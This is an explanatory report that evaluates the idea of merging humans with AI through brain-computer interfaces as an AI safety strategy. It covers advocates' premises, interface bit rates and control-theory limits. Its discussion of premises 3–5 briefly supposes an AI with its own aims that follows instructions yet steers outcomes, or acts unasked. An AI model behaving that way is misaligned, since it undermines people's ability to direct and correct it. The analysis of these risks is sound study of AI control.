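# Merging humans with AI as a safety strategy: what shared control research shows about who decides

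## The proposal to merge with AI and the premises it rests on

Some technologists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to surpass people at most kinds of thinking, and fear that people will then lose the power to direct it. One remedy they have proposed is to merge with AI, which here means coupling a person and an AI so closely that they act as one system. The usual means is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns measured brain activity into commands for a machine and in some designs also stimulates the brain. The best-known advocates of merging are Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and each has helped found a company that builds BCIs.

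### Who has proposed it

The idea is much older than either company. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped for a "very close coupling" in which people would set the goals, "at least in the early years", and judge the results, while computers did the clerical work in between. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected people and computers to work together for a fairly long time first, perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500.

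Musk argued for merging with AI on safety grounds. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop an implant that, in Fortune's summary, would let people operate a computer by thought and eventually receive information back from it. He explained his reasoning most fully the following year, in interviews for Wait But Why's blog post *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. His argument starts from how slowly people get information out of their heads. Someone using a phone is "moving two thumbs very slowly", and an AI with such a partner is "just going to go by itself, because it's too slow to talk to". Musk argued that the more separate the AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people. With a fast enough link, he said, it "wouldn't be 'other'". It would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system, the part of the brain behind hunger, fear and similar urges. He expected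 people who stay unmerged to live like house cats, which he called "a good outcome, by the way". He hoped for "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future". *Elon Musk's Brain Implant Startup Is Ready to Start Surgery* quotes him at Neuralink's first public demonstration, in 2019, still predicting that "ultimately we will achieve symbiosis with artificial intelligence".

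Altman reached a similar conclusion in *The Merge* in 2017, but his argument doesn't depend on communication speed. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humanity may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts up a larger one. Altman also thought the merge had already begun, since phones, social media feeds and search engines shaped what people did, felt and believed.

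Merge Labs, which takes its name from the essay's title and has Altman among its co-founders, raised $252 million in January 2026 from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company's long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that a device of this kind is "equally important as AGI itself" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human abilities). Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported that entrepreneurs and investors across Silicon Valley expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

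Others said much the same during 2026. At the TED conference, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix announced "the next major transition, the merger of humans and AI" (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). In August, Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, explained a move to Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals into text, and predicted that AIs will become "a natural, joyful extension of you". In September, Ray Kurzweil, long known for predicting that technology will let people transcend their biological brains, became an adviser to the BCI startup Subsense. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the event (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The policy writer Dean Ball is less enthusiastic, but in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* he finds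 it hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without, among other breakthroughs, an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

### Four meanings of "merger"

These people do not all have the same thing in mind, and some of them mean different things on different occasions.

In its most modest sense, merging with AI means having a faster interface to an AI that remains separate. Kurzweil's complaint that smartphones slow down access to the power of AI fits this sense. So, mostly, does a scene that Bashkansky sets in 2027. A researcher wearing a headband is confused by the labels on plots that an AI agent has made. Software turns the confusion into a written request to relabel the plots, and the agent complies. The agent runs elsewhere, and the researcher inspects its work on a screen.

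Musk envisions a closer union, in which the AI helps produce a person's own actions or thoughts. He calls the AI a "tertiary layer" on top of the limbic system and the cortex. According to Wait But Why, when the AI solved a problem, its owner would say "I got it" and would not think of crediting the AI. One less exotic version is the "AI operating systems that can interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, which OpenAI expects to benefit high-bandwidth interfaces. Such software would supply some of what the person appears to have said or done. When a person's and a machine's inputs jointly produce one stream of actions, the two form a coupled system.

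It is hard to draw a line between a fast interface and a coupled system. Bashkansky's scene has features of both, because the interface guesses so much that it writes part of the message. The model expands a researcher's vague thought into a complete sentence, using expectations about what someone in that situation might say. Later, the researcher makes coffee and thinks briefly about tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate. The agent decides that a certain plot should be updated before the lunch and starts work.

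Discussions of merging also cover biological enhancement, which needs no AI. In his essay, Altman predicts genetic enhancement as well as superhuman AI and brain-machine interfaces. Musk considered genetics but rejected it as "just too slow", because a person takes twenty years to grow up.

Finally, some people mean replacing the brain with software. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Torres (2026), a critic of the idea, quotes the remark in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Torres counts uploaded minds as a new species because they would have no bodies and could share memories at will. Torres also expects the very rich to keep uploading for themselves.

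The rest of this report focuses on the faster interface and the coupled system. It later discusses biological enhancement as a competing way to reach the same goal. It leaves out uploading because that would eliminate the brain that a merger would connect to AI.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Nerve cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can detect. According to Fortune (2024), Neuralink's N1 implant has about 1,000 electrodes spread over dozens of threads, each thinner than a human hair. A surgeon opens the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Cells there usually keep working after an injury cuts the path from brain to muscle. When someone with such an injury tries to move a hand, the pattern of pulses varies with the movement they attempt.

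The decoder, the software that estimates what the user intends from brain signals, has to learn those patterns. Typically, the user attempts a series of known movements while the device records the brain activity that goes with each, and engineers fit the software to these pairs. After that, the decoder estimates the intended movement from the activity alone, and the computer moves the cursor to match. Language decoding follows the same principle. According to Bashkansky, Conduit records people's brain activity along with the text they write, and trains a model to predict text of similar meaning from the activity.

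A decoder's output is always an estimate, and context can make it more accurate. Bashkansky compares this to satellite navigation in a city, where the signal is too noisy to determine a position by itself but becomes useful when combined with a map and a planned route.

Hardware also imposes a trade-off because, according to Core Memory, electrodes detect only nearby cells, and pushing them deeper for a cleaner signal risks damaging tissue and causing scarring that weakens the signal over time. An implant serves mainly the area where it sits, such as the motor cortex for controlling a cursor or the speech areas for producing speech. Merge Labs wants to avoid these limits by using ultrasound, which reaches centimetres into the brain, along with proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect. Most of the technology for this does not yet exist in a form suitable for a medical device.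 Subsense plans to use magnetic nanoparticles, taken in through the nose and controlled from a cap, and is still experimenting on mice. Conduit works from outside the head.

Apart from one half of Subsense's plan, all of this is reading, meaning that information passes from the brain to the machine. Writing goes the other way, with the device stimulating neurons so that the person sees, feels or perhaps knows something. If a device only reads, the AI's replies still arrive through the eyes and ears, and the user can examine them like any other message. The user might not recognise replies written directly into the brain as replies at all. Wait But Why discusses several possibilities with the technologist Ramez Naam. In the simplest, a fact looked up online appears as text in the mind's eye. In a more advanced one, the person just knows the fact and cannot tell whether it came from the cloud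 or from memory. Naam thought both were possible with enough time. Bashkansky also forecasts that reading will come first, with a serious effort at general-purpose writing only around 2030.

### Who has an implant in late 2026

People receive these implants for medical reasons. The first Neuralink recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for about eight years when he had the operation on 28 January 2024. Before that, he used a stick held in his mouth to tap at a screen. The implant decodes his intended movements so that he can move a cursor by thinking, and he uses it to play chess and video games, browse the web and send texts. Vance's magazine profile *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, overstates this when it describes him as someone who would have AI "fused right into his brain".

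More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The seven in the British trial all find it very difficult or impossible to use a computer, phone or tablet by hand, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Some participants in North America also control robotic arms, according to the centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

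Neuralink is one of several companies in the field, and Synchron and Onward began human trials of implants and related technology before it did. The Transmitter's *Building brain-computer interfaces at a neurotech company* (2026) covers Blackrock Neurotech, which develops implants that help people with brain and spinal cord conditions communicate and move. Paradromics (2026) is focusing on speech. In November it announced that it would build NVIDIA's AI computing hardware into its system, aiming for a delay of under 10 milliseconds.

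On 25 November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the start of LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface (BCI) in the country. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company uses to support its application to sell a device. LINK is for people with severe paralysis from ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. It will test whether they can control digital devices by thought, and whether doing so makes them more independent in daily tasks such as typing or operating assistive technology (Faisal 2026, *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*). The company has not disclosed how many people it will enrol. The implant remains investigational, and the approval does not allow Neuralink to market it (Silverman 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves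 Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

None of these trials is designed to test whether an implant helps anyone control an AI. Merge Labs also plans to begin with patients. Its co-founder Sumner Norman links the medical work to the larger ambition by saying that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so devices that restore a lost function can later add new ones.

### The argument in six premises

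The advocates have made their argument across interviews and essays. Musk supplies most of the steps, and the others supply the rest. The following version is one they could accept.

1. People will lose control of advanced AI mainly because they communicate with it too slowly.
2. A brain interface can widen that channel enough to matter.
3. In the coupled system, the person's intentions settle what the system does.
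4. If they stopped doing so, the person would notice.
5. The AI part of the system serves the person's aims.
6. Merged people can exist in time, and can keep up with AI systems attached to nobody.

Therefore people can stay in control of advanced AI by merging with it.

When Wait But Why objected that a computer would still think far faster than a person with an implant, Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". The conclusion should therefore be read as the modest claim that merging with AI improves people's chances without guaranteeing anything, and the premises need only be true enough to support that claim.

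Merger is supposed to remove the cause described in premise 1. If people lost control mainly because developers had given an AI the wrong goals, or because a single company owned all the powerful systems, talking to the AI faster would leave the main cause in place. Altman's version of the argument could do without this premise, since the danger he describes is rivalry between species. But it would depend more on premise 5, because two parties stop being rivals only if they come to want compatible things.

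Premise 2 is the reason the proposal calls for an implant. Engineers measure a channel by its information rate, the number of bits it conveys per second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. People already have voices and keyboards, so an interface has to be enough faster than those to change how much of an AI's activity a person can direct. Musk spoke of "orders of magnitude", which means multiplying the rate by ten several times over. The founders of Merge Labs started the company because they surveyed the field and concluded, in Blania's words, that "nothing right now is actually on the path", so their proposal, at least, should not be judged by existing devices.

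Premise 3 requires that the person decide what the coupled system does, which a fast channel alone does not guarantee. The person decides, in this sense, only if a different intention would have produced a different outcome. Suppose a robotic arm reaches for the cup on the table whatever its user intends. When the user happens to want the cup, the arm appears to work correctly, but the user has decided nothing. Musk's hope for a world of merged people depends on their intentions actually determining what happens. He said that if AI is tied to the will of a large number of people, the outcome "would be a function of their will".

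A person who has control at first can also lose it later. A decoder can drift, a software update can change how much the AI does unasked, and an intruder can break into the system. Wait But Why, though enthusiastic, warns that a hacker might alter someone's vote through a brain interface and "you wouldn't know it ever happened". People can complain, recalibrate or switch off only if they notice that something is wrong. Premise 4 says they would notice, because it ties the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an action, to actually doing so. The proposal depends more on this premise as the union gets closer, because an AI that feels like part of oneself no longer stands out as something to check.

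Premise 5 covers everything the person leaves to the AI. Even a person who makes the decisions, and would notice if they no longer did, relies on the AI to choose which facts to bring up, which options to offer and how to carry out the one selected. An AI with its own aims could follow every instruction and still steer the result. Advocates answer that merging would prevent this. Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who finds some comfort in the idea, suggests that an AI that is part of a person would have motives "intrinsically tied to ours", more firmly than programming could tie them. Musk's claim that a faster link makes an AI less likely to turn on people also falls under this premise.

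The last premise concerns timing and competition, not just the individual. Musk did not want superintelligence to arrive long before a merged interface was possible, and in 2017 he guessed that people without disabilities could be using one in eight to ten years. On competition, Wait But Why argues that if millions of people each hold a small share of the world's AI power, they can check one another and any AI that goes astray. That works only if an AI with no human attached cannot outperform them. Phoenix told the TED audience that "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", but he was comparing people who have implants with colleagues who do not, rather than with AI operating alone.

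## How fast people can send information through a brain interface

Premise 2 is that a brain interface can speed up communication between a person and an AI enough to matter. The record for controlling a cursor with an implant is 11.32 bits per second, which is slightly faster than most people are with a mouse and well below common estimates for speech. Musk hoped for rates orders of magnitude higher. Better electrodes could achieve that only if people form intentions much faster than they can express them by moving or speaking, and neuroscientists disagree about how much information the brain processes when a person acts.

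### How engineers count bits

An interface has a high information rate if it offers many options and the user can select the right one quickly and reliably. Engineers commonly use two formulas to calculate this rate.

The older formula goes back to Jonathan Wolpaw, a pioneer of BCI research, and gives the information in a single selection. If the user chooses among N equally likely options, and the interface registers the intended one with probability P, each selection carries

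B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)] bits.

The first term is the number of bits a perfect selection would carry. The other two terms are negative and subtract the uncertainty that errors leave. With four options and 90% accuracy, a selection carries 1.37 bits instead of 2. Multiplying B by the number of selections per second gives the rate. The formula is exact only if all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen by mistake, and it can give a positive rate for a device that nobody could use. At 50% accuracy with four options, it still yields 0.21 bits per selection, although someone typing that way would make as many mistakes as correct choices and make no progress.

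The "achieved bit rate" deals with this problem by treating a grid of targets as a keyboard on which the user has to fix every mistake:

achieved bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds.

One of the N targets has to serve as the delete key, which leaves N − 1 for writing. Undoing a wrong selection requires a correct selection of the delete key, so the formula subtracts the number of errors from the number of correct selections. If errors outnumber correct selections, the rate is zero.

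If the grid has 35 rows and 35 columns, or 1,225 targets, each net correct selection carries log₂(1,224), or about 10.3 bits. A rate of 11.32 bits per second then means about 1.1 net correct selections per second. A user who selected twelve right targets and one wrong one in ten seconds would score almost exactly that. On a six-by-six grid, where each selection carries 5.1 bits, the same score would take 2.2 net correct selections per second. Antipov (2026) points out in *Рекорд мозга* that laboratories use different tasks and counting methods, so their scores are hard to compare directly.

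These rates have little to do with how much data an implant transmits. The formulas count only information that affects which target the cursor lands on, and nearly all of a neural recording has no effect on that. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, the wireless link in Neuralink's N1 could carry data at about 100,000 times the rate its first user scored.

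### The human record

That first user, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 bits per second in 2024, with only about 15% of his implant's electrodes active. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that people without disabilities reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and that a later participant, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant known as P15 had reached 11.32, which is 19% above Arbaugh's rate and 9% above the company's previous record. Łysoń's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that six participants set personal bests and that three of them beat the previous record of 10.39.

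In the same announcement, Neuralink reported a larger advance in reliability. The signals an electrode picks up shift over time, so a decoder gradually loses accuracy and the user has to recalibrate it. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trial participants, without labels for what they intended at each moment. The model learned recurring patterns in the activity and passed the decoder a steadier version of the signal. Participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on calibration, and some now need about ten. Some decoders stayed accurate for over three weeks, and one still worked about 20 months after its calibration.

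Neuralink also showed a cursor that jumps straight to the object the software estimates the user wants. This saves the time needed to steer the cursor across the screen, but it replaces a movement the user could have corrected halfway with the software's guess about the goal.

More data may not bring comparable gains in speed. According to Łysoń, Neuralink's models that pool recordings from several participants have not yet improved live control. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans. The model helped on eight decoding tasks, but they concluded that making such models bigger seems unlikely to overcome the differences between sensors or the repetitive movements in the data.

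Other implants produce text directly from attempted handwriting, typing or speech. In a 2026 BrainGate study, a participant attempting to touch-type on an ordinary keyboard layout produced 110 characters a minute, with no wrong words in 81% of the test blocks, according to Live in the Future. Speech decoders are faster and have become dependable enough for daily life. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS who has used one independently for two years and works full time.

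Converting text to bits requires an assumption about how predictable the text is. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character, because a reader can usually guess what comes next. The table applies that estimate to decoders and to people without implants, counting five characters per word.

| Way of producing English | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source for the speed |
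|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted handwriting, implant (2021) | 18 | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Attempted typing, implant (2026) | 22 | 1.8 | Live in the Future |
| Attempted speech, implant (2023) | 62 | 5.2 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing by an advanced typist | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech at a comfortable narration speed | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

The cursor's rate of 11.32 bits per second is about twice the speech decoder's because the two were calculated differently. In a grid test, each selection counts in full because all the targets are equally likely. If text were counted the same way, as choices among 26 letters and a space, each character would carry about 4.8 bits, and the speech decoder's rate would be about 25 bits per second, more than twice the cursor record.

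Estimates for ordinary speech vary for a similar reason. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second, three times the figure in the table. They measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it, whereas Shannon based his estimate on a reader's predictions from much more of the preceding text. Comparing words per minute avoids this problem, and by that measure the 2023 speech decoder was about two-fifths as fast as comfortable narration.

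Unlike these devices, Brain2Qwerty v2 needs no surgery, because it uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Its developers recorded nine people typing English sentences for a total of 90 hours, or about 22,000 examples. One network turns the recording into characters, another combines these into words, and a fine-tuned language model corrects the result. Because the participants were actually typing, the keyboard had already recorded every letter that the decoder was trying to recover. The results show that the system can decode some text without surgery, but they give no evidence that it can send text faster than typing.

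### More than 200 bits per second in sheep

Paradromics has published a far higher figure. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues tested the company's Connexus implant in two sheep, with electrodes in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. They played the sheep rapid tones of various pitches and trained a neural network to identify each tone from brain activity recorded 10 to 60 milliseconds after the tone began. Nine to ten months after implantation, the average rate was 201.9 bits per second in one sheep and 230.1 in the other, with a delay of 56 milliseconds.

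The high rate depended on very short tones and peaked when they lasted about 10 milliseconds. If such tones follow one another without gaps, there are about 100 per second, so 200 bits per second comes to two bits per tone. That is the information gained by identifying one of four equally likely tones without error.

The information, however, came from the researchers who picked the tones, not the sheep, and a microphone in the room could have supplied it too. In one demonstration, text appeared on a screen as fast as a skilled reader can read. Paradromics explains that its team had assigned a sequence of five tones to each letter and played the sequences to a sheep.

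Paradromics describes its rates as 10 to 20 times those in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials, but this compares tones that experimenters put into a brain with choices that people sent out of one. The company also takes "high confidence" from exceeding the roughly 40 bits per second of transcribed speech. It is more careful in its account of a 2025 neuroscience meeting, where it acknowledges that performance on this test "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

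The test, called SONIC (Standard for Optimizing Neural Interface Capacity), is a hardware benchmark. Its designers chose a stimulus that changes fast enough not to limit the device, which is sensible for comparing devices. The rate fell when electrodes were randomly left out, and it was still climbing with all of the roughly 420 in use. Even with a delay of only 6 milliseconds, the rate stayed above 100 bits per second. A few hundred electrodes can therefore recover much more than 10 bits per second from a brain, at least where the activity closely follows a fast external signal. Motor cortex activity during a decision may contain less of this kind of detail.

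*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three measures of a brain interface. The first is its physical capacity, set by its electrodes and their precision. The second is how much of the recorded information lets software tell one brain state from another. The third, which is smaller, is how much the person selects, recognises and authorises as something they mean to express. The SONIC figure is of the second kind, but Premise 2 requires a high rate of the third, because an AI that picks up what someone is hearing has not received an instruction.

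This matters more as recordings improve. A word can become active in the language areas because the person is reading it, or has considered it and rejected it. The brain can also prepare a movement and then cancel it. A better implant would pick up more of this activity, along with signs of tiredness, surprise or confusion, and an AI could use it to guess what the person wants, as in Bashkansky's scene with the confused researcher. The guess may be right and may save the researcher the trouble of writing, but somebody still has to check it, and checking takes time, which lowers the rate of authorised expression.

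### The dispute over 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that better electrodes won't make brain interfaces much faster, because the person limits the speed. They estimate that human behaviour as a whole conveys information at about 10 bits per second.

They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist produces two words, or ten characters, a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. Meister explained the same result another way in an interview with The Transmitter: a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

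Zheng and Meister argue that finger speed isn't what limits typists, because typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters using the same keys. They also looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A recent world record took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor absorbed roughly 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits per second, and a champion at memorising binary digits reached 4.9.

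The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second. Even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister therefore think that the brain reduces this input to the few bits it needs for the next action, and that it handles one task at a time. In their view, people feel they have far more thoughts than they can express because they could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistake this for thinking them all at once. They call this "the Musk illusion", and predict that Musk, with an implant, would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

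The figure of 10 bits per second is less firm than it sounds. Zheng and Meister's own table of human abilities runs from about 5 bits per second to 50, with reading at 28 to 45, object recognition at 30 to 50, and speech at Coupé's figure of 39. Part of the spread comes from different ways of counting, as it does for speech. But every entry is within a factor of about five of 10, so the uncertainty gives little support to hopes of a thousandfold gain.

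The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate of 10 bits per second left out most of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use unconsciously to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would raise the total enormously. He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Yet Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, which matter most here because someone directing an AI is consciously choosing what it should do. The signals that control balance add nothing to those instructions.

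In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Paradromics chief executive Matt Angle estimates that posture alone conveys about 465 bits per second. He gives each of 14 major joint groups ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second (14 × log₂10 × 10). But this assumes that every joint can jump to any position every tenth of a second, regardless of where it just was and where the other joints are. Real posture is highly predictable, so the estimate is too high. Counting the keys on a keyboard would overestimate how much information a typist conveys for the same reason.

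Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* adds the example of a pianist, arguing that reading a score, listening, interpreting and working the pedals at the same time must take far more than 10 bits per second. Jiang plausibly answers that when a skilled solver turns the face of a Rubik's cube, the choice of which face to turn is simple. Trained movements, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism handle the many details of the turn, so the solver doesn't decide each one afresh.

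Angle's better argument is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice takes one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss the fun of the game. This is a strong reason to build better implants for people who want to move or see again, but a much weaker reason to expect better control of AI. Angle nearly concedes this when he writes that, judged purely by tasks, the data rates of present implants "are already sufficient for us to abandon our bodies".

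He also points out that even a slow message requires a good sensor. A speed camera has to take a sharp picture of a number plate, even though the plate's characters take only a few dozen bits to send. An implant likewise needs many good electrodes to recover a few bits reliably from noisy activity spread across the brain. If Zheng and Meister are right, electrode research is still worthwhile, and its main benefits will be accuracy and stability.

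### Whether the limit lies in the electrodes or the person

For text, the devices are still the main limit. People without speech impairments talk more than twice as fast as the 2023 decoder, so decoders can get faster before they reach the pace at which people can put words together. For cursors, the limit has probably begun to shift to the person. Arbaugh came close to the speed of a mouse user with most of his electrodes not working. After two years of work on hardware and software, P15 was only 19% faster than him, though decoders improved much more in how long they last. The comparison is rough because the two participants differ in more than their equipment. Finding the next target on a screen also takes time, whatever moves the cursor.

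An implant might still be modestly faster than the body. Neuralink says 11.32 bits per second is already more than most people without disabilities achieve, and an implant could make a cursor jump to its target without waiting for a hand to move. It might also record thoughts that people never get round to typing, which would save effort even if the rate stayed the same. Together, these gains would still be smaller than the orders-of-magnitude increase Musk had in mind.

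His version of premise 2 could still hold if the brain contains a stream of finished intentions much faster than anything people express. Zheng and Meister have not ruled this out. Their tasks measure how fast people can act, or can absorb and remember arbitrary material, and both might be slower than private thought. Jiang considers the size of any such stream an open empirical question but doubts that it is large, since the brain evolved to run a body at the body's own speed. In a convincing test, someone who can speak normally would use an implant to send messages they had chosen, and confirm them, several times faster than they could say them aloud. None of the records comes from a test like that. The evidence so far supports premise 2 for people whose injury or illness has cut off their usual channels. For everyone else, an implant would have to be faster than speech, and none has been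 so far.

How serious this is for the merger proposal depends on how many bits a person needs to stay in control, which may be far fewer than Musk supposed.

### From the machine to the brain

Sending information into the brain is at a much earlier stage. Neuralink's N1 only reads, according to ElonX. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* describes a 2014 experiment in which a person in India used a BCI to send the word "hola" to a person in France. Each letter took five bits, so the word took 20, and the researchers sent seven copies, 140 bits in all. The message travelled from India by email, and a robot then delivered the bits as magnetic pulses to a chosen spot on the receiver's head. Software then took a majority vote across the copies for each bit.

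It is hard for an implant to improve on the eyes as a route into the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second. Reading already delivers 28 to 45 bits per second that a person can use. Researchers have tried to send images along the same route with retinal implants, which stimulate cells in the eye. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of effort every recipient was still legally blind, and suggested having a computer describe the scene aloud instead. Angle agrees that a spoken description probably helps more than an implant that can produce 100 small flashes of light. He hopes that devices could one day create a rich impression with less data by stimulating areas where the brain has already condensed information from the senses.

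The eyes and ears already take in far more information than anyone can use, so an AI would gain little speed by writing directly to the brain. Any benefit would have to come from conveying things that words and pictures convey badly, such as touch or a physical skill. Implants can already produce some sense of touch, which has helped people control a robotic arm. Skills are harder to transfer. Jiang points out that a pianist's pattern of brain activity fits that pianist's own hands, muscles and years of correction, so copying it into another brain would not produce another pianist. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas.

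## How much information control requires

Ten bits per second is plenty for controlling some things and far too little for others. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep systems on course, gives exact minimum rates for simple systems. Those rates help test premise 1, that people will lose control of advanced AI mainly because they communicate with it too slowly. They suggest that people lose control through slow communication when they correct a fast-moving system by hand. Speed matters much less when people set goals for a machine that handles the details, because then the hard part is knowing what to ask for and when to object.

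### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used a game to derive a basic limit on control. One player stands for the disturbances that upset a system, and the other is a regulator that tries to keep the system steady. The disturbance player picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. If no column contains the same outcome twice, the regulator has to change columns whenever the row changes to keep the outcome the same. With three columns, it can do this for at most three rows, so a table with nine rows produces at least three different outcomes.

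Measured in bits, the limit is

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

where each V is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. In the example, 3.2 − 1.6 leaves 1.6 bits, which is three outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. One consequence is that a regulator's power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

The law is the best support for premise 1. If an AI can do many different things and a person can send it only a few different corrections, much of what it does will go uncorrected. One of Ashby's exercises describes a general whose opponent has ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general receives 576,000 bits of intelligence a day from signallers and can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. Countering every move would take ten million bits a day in each direction. An implant that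 sent orders thirty times faster would let the general send enough of them, but the general would still learn less than 6% of what the enemy was doing.

Other systems need much less. In another of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together, these signals carry about 6.3 bits per second, a little over half the record for a cursor implant. In practice, this is normally enough to deal with gusts, traffic and shoals.

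### The data-rate theorem

Unlike Ashby's law, the data-rate theorem for linear systems accounts for how quickly errors grow. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the current error by a fixed growth factor λ, and a controller then adds a correction. The controller can't see the error, so it relies on messages from someone who can.

Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies within a range of 8 centimetres, and that errors double at every step. After one step the range is 16 centimetres. The controller can learn from a one-bit message which half contains the error, which brings the range back to 8, and then shift the system to centre that range on the target. One bit per step is therefore just enough to keep the uncertainty from growing. Two bits would cut the range from 16 centimetres to 4. With no messages, the range would reach 82 metres after ten steps.

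In general, each step multiplies the range by |λ|, and a message of R bits divides it by 2ᴿ. The range shrinks only if R is greater than log₂|λ|. A system with several independent errors needs

R > sum of log₂|λᵢ| over every growth factor larger than 1,

because errors that die out by themselves need no messages. Tatikonda and Mitter proved a general version of the theorem, and Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, extended it to systems that random disturbances keep knocking off course.

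Controlling an error that doubles every tenth of a second takes more than 10 bits per second. Controlling one that doubles every hour takes only a little more than one bit an hour, or about 0.0003 bits per second. The required rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time. For a single growing error, raising the rate far above 10 bits per second therefore helps only if the error doubles in much less than a tenth of a second. People would struggle to correct such errors anyway, because even an error that doubles every tenth of a second grows eightfold in the 0.3 seconds a person might take to react.

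Advocates of merging could point out that the information needed to correct separate errors adds up. Correcting a thousand independent errors, each doubling once a minute, takes about 17 bits per second in total. Someone personally correcting thousands of AI agents could need to send more bits per second than they can, even if no single agent went wrong quickly. This is a valid argument for a faster channel, provided that the person has to make all the corrections and can keep track of a thousand errors at once.

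The theorem applies to linear systems, so we can't use it to calculate a figure for advanced AI, which is nonlinear. A linear approximation of a nonlinear system works well near a single operating point but hardly at all for the system's overall behaviour, as Kawan and Yüksel (2019) explain in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*. Noise also raises the requirement. On many noisy channels, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, the chance of a large error falls only slowly with its size, even if the average rate is high enough. A brain interface is a noisy channel, so the formula gives only a minimum for it.

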